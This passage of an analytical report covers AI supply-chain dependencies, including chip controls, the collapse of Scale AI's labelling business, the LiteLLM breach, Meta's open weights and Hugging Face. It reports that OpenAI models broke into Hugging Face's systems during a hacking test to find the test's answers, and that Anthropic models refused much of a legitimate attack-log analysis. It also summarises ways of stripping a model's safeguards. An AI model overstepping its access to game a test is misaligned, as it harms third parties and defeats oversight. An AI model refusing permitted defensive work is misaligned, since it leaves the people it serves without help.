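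Smuggling has weakened the controls, but it is hard to measure by how much. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's latest figure is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it would be enough for about 1.1 million H100s. Enforcement is also in dispute. House Democrats want records of an investigation into the Megaspeed case, which involves suspected diversion in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules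 as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Losing the lever while the chips keep coming

Governments use the chip supply to track and limit AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the standard explanation of why this works. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips (unlike published algorithms), chips are easy to count, and few companies make them. To enforce a limit on training, or check whether another country was keeping to one, a government would probably start with the customer lists of Nvidia and TSMC.

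The chokepoint therefore supplies chips and also lets the United States and its allies withhold them, and this second function can disappear even as supply improves. If Huawei and SMIC learned to make accelerators as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, the world would have no fewer chips and would be better protected against an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, but the United States and its allies could no longer deny chips to a developer. A removal test that measured only the number of chips available worldwide would not detect that loss.

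Critics argue that the controls are bringing this about, because every sale Nvidia loses in China gives Huawei money for its next chip and gives Chinese programmers a reason to write software for it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but later figures also show its share falling. Nvidia had 34% of the market in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC summarised in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Its shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000 accelerators, while Huawei's rose 86% to 572,000.

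Defenders reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first large AI accelerator in 2019, three years before the October 2022 controls. They also object to counting chips without considering their computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. Some of Huawei's output also relied on TSMC rather than replacing it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies.

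Both sides are probably partly right. Limits on buying chips increased demand for Chinese chips, while limits on buying equipment held back the quality and number of chips China could make. The market shares can't be used to separate the two effects, particularly because China's government was also steering buyers away from Nvidia. McGuire's forecast also depends on SMIC remaining without EUV machines. If the prototype that Reuters described leads to mass production soon after 2030, US leverage may last only a few more years whatever Washington does. Selling freely to China would not preserve that leverage either, because the US would have given up restricting sales.

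### A blockade of Taiwan

In a widely quoted analysis from December 2022, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. It assumed that all of Taiwan's trade with the world would stop, and it left out sanctions and most knock-on effects. The largest part of the total, up to $1.6 trillion a year, was revenue that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips would lose.

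Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cost 5% of world output in the first year and that a war would cost 10%, or about $10 trillion. In its war scenario, the world loses its supply of Taiwanese chips, trade between China and the United States and its allies shrinks drastically, and financial markets suffer a severe shock.

The chip losses in both estimates depend on an assumption about how much production stops when one component is missing. Changing that assumption greatly changed the results in Diem and colleagues' simulation of Hungary, and the Nexperia dispute suggests that a pessimistic assumption is reasonable for cars. Both estimates also predate most of the AI boom, and TSMC's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since the end of 2023.

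TSMC got through the helium shock with stocks, other suppliers and open ports, but a blockade would leave only the stocks. Electricity might run out before materials did, since Taiwan makes about half of its power from imported gas and stores less than two weeks' supply of it. In April 2026, with Hormuz closed, TSMC reassured investors that the government had secured enough gas through at least May, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). Those cargoes could still come by sea from elsewhere, which a blockade would prevent.

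Neither estimate covers AI separately, and AI would probably suffer differently from other industries. A phone maker without new chips has nothing to sell, but an AI developer could keep running existing models on the accelerators it already owns, which generally last several years, according to Epoch AI. It would lose growth in computing power. If the world's stock doubled every year, a twelve-month halt in deliveries would leave developers with half the computing power they had planned for, and a two-year halt with a quarter. Taiwan's customers could not quickly replace the lost chips elsewhere, because Samsung's contract chip business is less than a tenth the size of TSMC's and a new factory takes years to build.

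### Who would go without

A shortage that slowed frontier training might help safety, because evaluators and governments would have more time to study each generation of models. But it could also hurt safety work more than it hurt the developers. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Outside researchers who need a lot of computing power generally have to rent it from one of these five or from a smaller cloud company.

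The memory market is a plausible guide to how a shortage of advanced chips would affect different buyers, although no such shortage has yet tested this. In the memory market, large customers with long-term contracts got their supplies, while smaller buyers faced prices they could hardly pay. A university group or a nonprofit evaluator would be among the smaller buyers. Researchers could continue work on small models with chips they already own. The first work to become unaffordable would be tests that run a frontier model thousands of times, or that retrain a large open-weight model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

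Developers would face a similar choice internally, since chips used to monitor a model's behaviour could instead serve paying customers. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a cut to the safety team's chips, because the team would keep the same staff and run fewer experiments.

Public computing centres are the obvious fallback in a chip shortage, but some offer more protection than others. The US government's pilot programme for AI researchers, which began in 2024, relies partly on computing time that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate, and a company short of chips may well stop donating. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, would keep running through a shortage, but its chips would fall further behind the most advanced ones each year if the government could not buy more.

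## Scale AI's loss of customers in 2025

Labelled training data is much easier to replace than an accelerator. Within about a week in June 2025, several big customers lost confidence in Scale AI, one of the best-connected sellers of such data. These customers took their work elsewhere and kept releasing models.

### What labelling companies do, and what they learn

Scale started in 2016, using large numbers of contractors to tag text and images, for example by marking the pedestrians in a photograph taken from a car. To help train a chatbot, a contractor might instead write a good answer for the model to imitate, or read two answers from an unfinished model and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model rates highly. As chatbots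 improved, fewer people could spot their mistakes, so Scale began hiring historians, nurses and scientists. By 2025 one annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), which reprints a Reuters report.

Developers have to reveal a lot to buy this work, often including proprietary data and prototypes. Their instructions are revealing too. A rival that saw an order for 5,000 hard questions on tax law, with a marking scheme, would learn what the next model is supposed to be good at and how its developer defines a good answer. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had left thousands of pages of project material in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Some of it concerned work for Google, xAI and Meta.

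### A week in June

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it was paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta and took a few colleagues with him. He kept his seat on Scale's board, according to Nolan's *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (2025).

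Several of Scale's customers compete with Meta, and after Meta took its stake in Scale, they had to wonder what Meta could learn about their plans. They feared capture, in which Scale would start to serve Meta at their expense. No evidence has emerged that Meta obtained a rival's data, and its stake reportedly carried no votes. But customers had no good way to check, and they could buy from other suppliers.

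Google, the biggest of these customers, had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Within two days of the announcement, Reuters' sources said Google planned to leave and had talked to several of Scale's rivals. They also said Microsoft was backing away and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to leave.

Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep using Scale as one of many suppliers, and that AI companies would slow innovation if they shut each other out. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), a spokesperson said that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it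 needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

OpenAI's account is mostly believable, although it had an obvious reason to play down both its dependence on Scale and its fear of Meta. Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months, and Reuters' sources agreed. Friar's promise is harder to reconcile with OpenAI having already decided to leave completely. Most likely, OpenAI had been cutting its orders for some time, and the deal led it to stop altogether. Google had also been spreading its data work among more suppliers for over a year. The Meta deal therefore explains only part of the business Scale lost, though it probably explains why so many customers pulled back at once.

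### Where the work went

Scale's rivals reported gains almost immediately. The chief executive of Handshake said that demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, described a "huge influx" of demand from customers leaving Scale. Turing's chief executive told Reuters that AI labs now considered neutrality essential, but gave no figure. All four companies were advertising to the same few customers, and a rush of enquiries may not lead to completed work.

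Mercor's sales are better evidence. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). But about half of that period came before the deal, when Mercor was already growing fast. Mercor's revenue figures are also gross, so they include money that goes straight to contractors, as Dina points out in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

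In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly and that market demand had shifted. It is unclear how much revenue Scale lost, because it is a private company that doesn't publish accounts. Reuters' sources expected its government and self-driving-car customers to stay, and extra orders from Meta may have replaced some of the lost revenue. But TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers in Meta's new unit were also buying data from two of Scale's rivals, Mercor and Surge AI.

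Model releases did not visibly slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Google may have been delayed, since Gemini 3 came eight months after Gemini 2.5, which had followed Gemini 2.0 by less than four months. But the gap between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 was ten months, when Google was still buying from Scale. Release dates are also a crude measure, because a developer with worse data could release a slightly worse model on schedule without anyone outside the company knowing.

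### Why Scale was easy to replace

Scale's customers were in much the same position as the six hypothetical developers who lose their labeller but already have a second supplier. OpenAI bought from many companies, and Google had spent more than a year finding alternatives. One competitor, Surge AI, was larger than Scale. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge had taken in more than $1 billion the year before.

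Two of Reuters' sources said that Google could move its work quickly because of how labelling contracts are structured. Customers generally order the work project by project, so they can leave by not placing the next order.

The workers could move as well, since most are freelancers who work online and can sign up with several companies at once. Some of Scale's own staff also went to competitors. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive, had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. A co-founder of Mercor replied that the company had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in its trade secrets.

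The substitution time was probably only weeks, counting from the deal, but Google had already been preparing for a year or more. A developer that bought everything from Scale would have taken longer, because it would have had to find new suppliers, test their work and teach their contractors what it wanted.

Scale's independence as a tester of models may be harder to replace. Scale publishes rankings of models from Meta and its competitors, and in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Scale continued to publish rankings after the deal, but Meta now owns nearly half of the company.

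### The break-in at Mercor

By early 2026 Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all used Mercor, a company founded in 2023. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. Users downloaded LiteLLM 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web, and an estimated 36% of cloud environments contained it.

The attack on Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their code for security flaws. This apparently gave the group a password or key for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. On 24 March 2026 two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared there and stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). That date is almost certainly right, because Mercor traces the intrusion into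 its own systems to the same day, though The Next Web gives 27 March.

At the usual rate, people and automated systems would download LiteLLM about 90,000 times in those forty minutes, although many of them would ask for an older version. The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to a server that the attackers controlled. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), somebody then had access to some of the company's systems until 30 March and downloaded personal data.

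The scale of the breach is disputed. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web reports that the claimed material also included video interviews and identity documents. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Mercor (2026) counters that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Both claims could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

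The evidence that developers' secrets leaked is weaker. WIRED reported that the intruder might have obtained details of how Mercor's customers train their models. Mercor says the impact on customers was very limited, because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed losing anything important.

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing the breach. Meta later ended the relationship, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the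 past few months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's exit, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. By July Mercor was discussing a $20 billion valuation with investors, twice its valuation the previous October.

Scale lost customers over a leak that may never have happened, while Mercor had a real break-in and apparently kept most of its customers. One likely reason is that a company can repair its security after a break-in, but Scale could not undo Meta's ownership. Another reason, more worrying for the developers, may be that Mercor had become harder to replace than Scale had been.

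### Dependence on software that customers never see

Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,500 organisations. The developers that bought data from Mercor had not chosen its software, and many may not have known that it used LiteLLM, let alone that LiteLLM depended on Trivy. A map of business deals would probably not show either dependency.

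This danger already existed at Scale, which had exposed customers' documents without being hacked and may also have used LiteLLM. But developers that had moved work to Mercor because they worried about who owned Scale now depended on the security of two pieces of free software, a risk unrelated to ownership.

Using more suppliers also makes a loss of supply less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose a developer uses three labelling companies, each with an independent 5% chance of closing and 5% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that all three close is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 20 for a single supplier. The developer can limit the damage from a leak by giving each company only part of its plans. However, if all three install the same compromised library, they may all leak at once.

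After March, LiteLLM added isolated environments and stronger security checks to its release process. On 21 October 2026, attackers broke into the new process and published another malicious version through it that stole passwords and keys, as LiteLLM (2026) reported. The March attack had not affected customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package, because that package did not use the malicious files on PyPI. In October, the attackers also distributed the malware through the registries for those packages, and LiteLLM's own system had signed it as genuine.

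## Meta's retreat from open-weight models and its return

Meta, which bought nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025, was a supplier as well as a customer. Since 2023 it had been giving away Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. It released Llama 4 two months before the Scale deal, then no other major open-weight language model for sixteen months. This was a withdrawal, like Koçulu's removal of left-pad from npm, but Meta's users lost only the models that would have come next, not those they had already downloaded and depended on.

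### Who needs the weights

A customer of a closed model has to send its data to the developer's computers, and the developer can raise the price or retire the model. A business that has the weights can avoid these problems by running the model on its own machines. Rising running costs and a wish for control have made businesses more interested in open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

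Governments use open weights to get models that work in their own languages without training them from scratch. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Meta's Llama and on Google's open-weight Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Some safety experiments can't be done with prompts alone. They require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on closed models. For example, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activity of chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests, then calculated the average difference between the two. When they erased that difference from a model's activity, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.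 When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They tested 13 models, including five Llama, four Qwen and two Gemma models.

Nobody seems to have counted how many safety papers depend on Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Some indirect evidence comes from research on models that reorder search results, where *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes starting from somebody else's open weights as the "dominant approach". The researchers trained their own models instead, using only a handful of chips for most of their experiments, and got competitive results. A university can therefore replace a small, specialised model, but it can't replace a large general one. Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, appears only in capable models.

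Some closed developers sell a partial substitute: they retrain a model on the customer's data without handing over the weights. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found a weaker effect in an open Qwen model. OpenAI's service did not give access to GPT-4o's internals, so outsiders who wanted to know what had changed inside the model had to study the effect in open models.

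### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

| Date | Model | What Meta released |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights for approved researchers, which somebody leaked within about a week |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, free for most businesses |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights, including a model with 405 billion parameters |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights for two models, but not for the largest |
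| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights for a small model, with few conditions |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, with limits on commercial use |

Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry even though its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Llama 4 damaged that standing. Meta advertised the model's high rank on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

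Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from the unit that Alexandr Wang left Scale to run. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

Meta kept the promise nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it announced the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the promised model under a new name. According to AiSeek's report on the release (2026), Meta had released Muse Wonder three days earlier and acknowledged that it was more capable than Muse Spark Open. Muse Wonder's weights apparently remain closed.

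The two open Muse models suit different users. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 816 gigabytes and fits on two of Apple's largest desktop computers, which have 512 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining it with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 13 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 163 Nvidia H100 chips. Retraining Muse Glimmer the same way would fill six. Methods that train a small number of added parameters need less memory for either model, but a university group that wants to retrain a whole model will probably get more use out of Muse Glimmer.

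Zuckerberg said Meta returned to open weights because a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Both explanations may be true. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away but doesn't depend on doing so. It could easily stop again if its models took the lead.

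### Downloads had already moved

Meta's retreat would have done more damage if everybody had still been using American models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For most comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

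Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, and the United States as a whole had more than 60%. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the US share was 15.8% and China's was 17.1%. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, together accounted for 14%. Much of the rest went to volunteers and online communities, whose share began to grow in 2022 when Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, attracted thousands of hobbyists.

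China's lead over the United States is too small to mean much. The most downloaded publisher of the year, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community that repackages other developers' models to run well on ordinary computers. The data credit those downloads to the community rather than to the Chinese or American company that trained the original. They also leave out downloads from Chinese websites, so they probably understate the use of Chinese models. The fall in the American share is much too large for either problem to explain.

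Meta's retreat can't explain the fall either, since the fall began in 2022 and continued while Llama was at its most popular. By the time Meta withdrew, substitutes for its models were already widely used. Comparing downloads in 2024 and 2026 and attributing the change to Meta's absence would be the same mistake as attributing all of Monterey's extra sea otters to the death of the sea stars.

Longpre and colleagues also found that developers disclose less about how they trained their models. The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures cover only the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads. Without the data, safety researchers often can't tell whether a model solved a test or was trained on the answers. They also can't trace a dangerous skill to the training text that produced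 it. But Meta had not disclosed the data for its main Llama models since Llama 2, so researchers lost little access to training data when it withdrew.

By August 2026, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American models, according to Nolan. Alibaba, another Chinese company, released the weights of smaller models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship. Meta's policy is now similar, so the supply of the most capable open weights probably depends on a few companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

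### What users lost during the gap

Most people who just wanted a good model to run could replace Llama almost immediately. Existing Llama models also kept working, though they became dated. A safety researcher could still publish an experiment on Llama 3 in 2026, but the results might not hold for newer models that reason at length and use tools.

Organisations that can't use Chinese models had a harder time. An American defence contractor, for example, could hardly build a product on Qwen. It could use smaller American open-weight models from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which released two in August 2025. Some American politicians have talked about banning open models, according to Constellation Research, and Zuckerberg has argued against restricting foreign ones. If the United States restricted Chinese models and Meta withdrew again, American users would lose the main supplier and its replacements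 at once. In 1993, Mills, Soule and Doak warned ecologists about this kind of joint loss.

The replacements also came from developers with different testing practices. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This gap matters most to businesses that use a model without modifying it, such as a company building a customer service chatbot. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards from an American model too.

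Meta's own testing is hard to judge from outside. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and tested the model under its safety framework, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Meta reported that the model met the requirements for release, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". A company can fix or withdraw a closed model if outsiders find a problem in the report, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

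### Whether fewer releases would be safer

Some people would welcome a company's decision to stop releasing open weights, because they think each more capable release permanently adds to what criminals can do. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them, and safeguards are cheap to remove. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. And no company can watch what people do with a model on their own computers, whereas the provider of a closed model can block a user who keeps asking how to attack a power grid.

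The usual reply is to ask how much that particular release adds to what criminals could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this addition the marginal risk, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. If an equally capable model from DeepSeek is already available, an attacker loses nothing when Meta exits. The argument for withdrawal is much stronger for the developer of the most capable open model. Meta was probably not that developer after Llama 4, so its absence can't have reduced risk by much. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, the effect might be larger, but only until another developer caught up.

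A developer can also try to release a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, rather than one that refuses to share it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did little harm to other abilities, and the models still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a web search. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

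The remaining dispute is over how much open weights help the people defending against attacks. Hugging Face unexpectedly provided an example in July 2026.

### The website that hosts the models

Nearly everyone who releases open weights relies on one company, Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it too, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Its revenue is only about $150 million a year (Estrada, 2026), roughly what Google alone paid Scale AI in 2024.

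Hugging Face also employs the people who maintain much of the software for running models at home. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which let people run the first Llama models on an ordinary computer, partly by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen. This shrinks a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models locally, rely on llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how Gerganov and his core team became Hugging Face employees in February 2026.

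Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers had accepted. The companies that train models typically contributed none of the changes needed to run their models in llama.cpp, and left the work to the core team and volunteers. Individual contributors made about 65% of all changes in the project's early months but only about 30% by 2026. Anyone can copy and continue the code, so Hugging Face could not take it away. But if Hugging Face stopped paying the core team, somebody would have to find new maintainers, and there are fewer unpaid ones than there used to be.

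Mirrors offer some protection if Hugging Face's website fails. Xinference's *Download Sources*, the manual for another program that runs models, lists Hugging Face as the default source and gives two alternatives. One is hf-mirror, which passes on Hugging Face's files and so would get no new ones if Hugging Face closed. The other is ModelScope, a separate website that Alibaba runs. CNCF's *The problem* (2026) puts ModelScope's collection at more than 10,000 models, when Hugging Face had more than a million.

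The danger is smaller than this gap suggests, because downloads are concentrated. Longpre and colleagues found that half of all downloads over five years went to the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. A new host could therefore meet much of the demand by copying a few thousand models, if somebody still had the files. Large developers already use several hosts. Meta, for example, put the weights of Muse Spark Open on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as on Hugging Face.

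Researchers would lose more than businesses, because they often need obscure models, such as one that a graduate student trained to behave badly so that others could practise detecting bad behaviour. A model like that may have 50 downloads and no other copy.

### The breach of July 2026

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had done it.

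The damage was small for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and checked that its published software was clean. OpenAI later said its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, but that it had found nothing else as serious.

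Hugging Face closed the route the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also brought in outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens. The website apparently stayed available throughout. OpenAI shut down the unreleased prototype that had taken part.

Tampering with popular models would have been far worse. Many programs download models from Hugging Face automatically, so altered weights could have reached thousands of companies within hours, much as the malicious versions of LiteLLM did in March. Altered weights would also be harder to spot than malicious code, since they are billions of numbers. The simplest check is to compare the file with a copy from another source, which is another reason to keep weights on several hosts.

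During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The models refused much of the work because a log of an attack closely resembles a request for help with one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days, and did not require sending any stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

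So an American company fell back on open weights from China after an attack by American closed models. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders choose and test an open-weight model before they need it. This is only one case, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open weights. A closed developer could also give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a victim would need to have arranged that before the attack.

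Relations between the two companies cooled afterwards. On 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). By 27 July, Hugging Face was asking OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either request (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

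### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Estrada concludes that Nvidia was paying more for the company's position at the centre of open-source AI than for its business. Such a position is close to the definition of a keystone, although the price reflects only what Nvidia expects.

Hugging Face had long avoided depending on one backer. Its investors include the competitors Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it did not want a dominant investor. Lee and colleagues argue that rivals were willing to share the platform because it was neutral. The sale therefore raises the same fear of capture that led Scale AI's customers to leave.

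Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia says it also joined more than 200 companies and organisations in July in signing an open letter supporting open weights. The US Justice Department is still examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

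Nvidia could keep every promise and still gradually tilt the platform towards its own chips. Lee and colleagues found an example in llama.cpp that predates the deal. The program can use graphics chips from many manufacturers through Vulkan, a shared standard. Nvidia's engineers contributed almost nothing to its Vulkan code until late 2024, but by 2026 they were making about half of the changes. One change added support for a Vulkan feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other manufacturers' chips could follow.

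## OpenAI's safety teams from 2024 to 2026

Changes to a company's safety staff are much harder to follow than changes to llama.cpp's code, which anyone can look up, because the evidence consists mostly of resignation posts, leaked memos and short statements from spokespeople. OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. From May 2024 to February 2026, it closed three safety groups. In July 2026, it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive and, according to a report that OpenAI disputes, broke up the team that tested for catastrophic risks.

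### What a safety team does

A frontier developer's safety staff do four kinds of work. Researchers look for ways to make models behave as people intend and to check that they do. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They often test a version without safeguards to find out the worst the model could do. Before a launch, someone has to compare the results with the company's safety framework and decide whether to release the model, delay it or add protections. Other staff monitor models after launch and, increasingly, when the company uses them internally.

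| Work | What it requires | Could an outsider take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Skilled people, chips and, for some experiments, a model's weights | Mostly, using open-weight models |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Early access to the model, and enough time | Yes, if the developer allows it |
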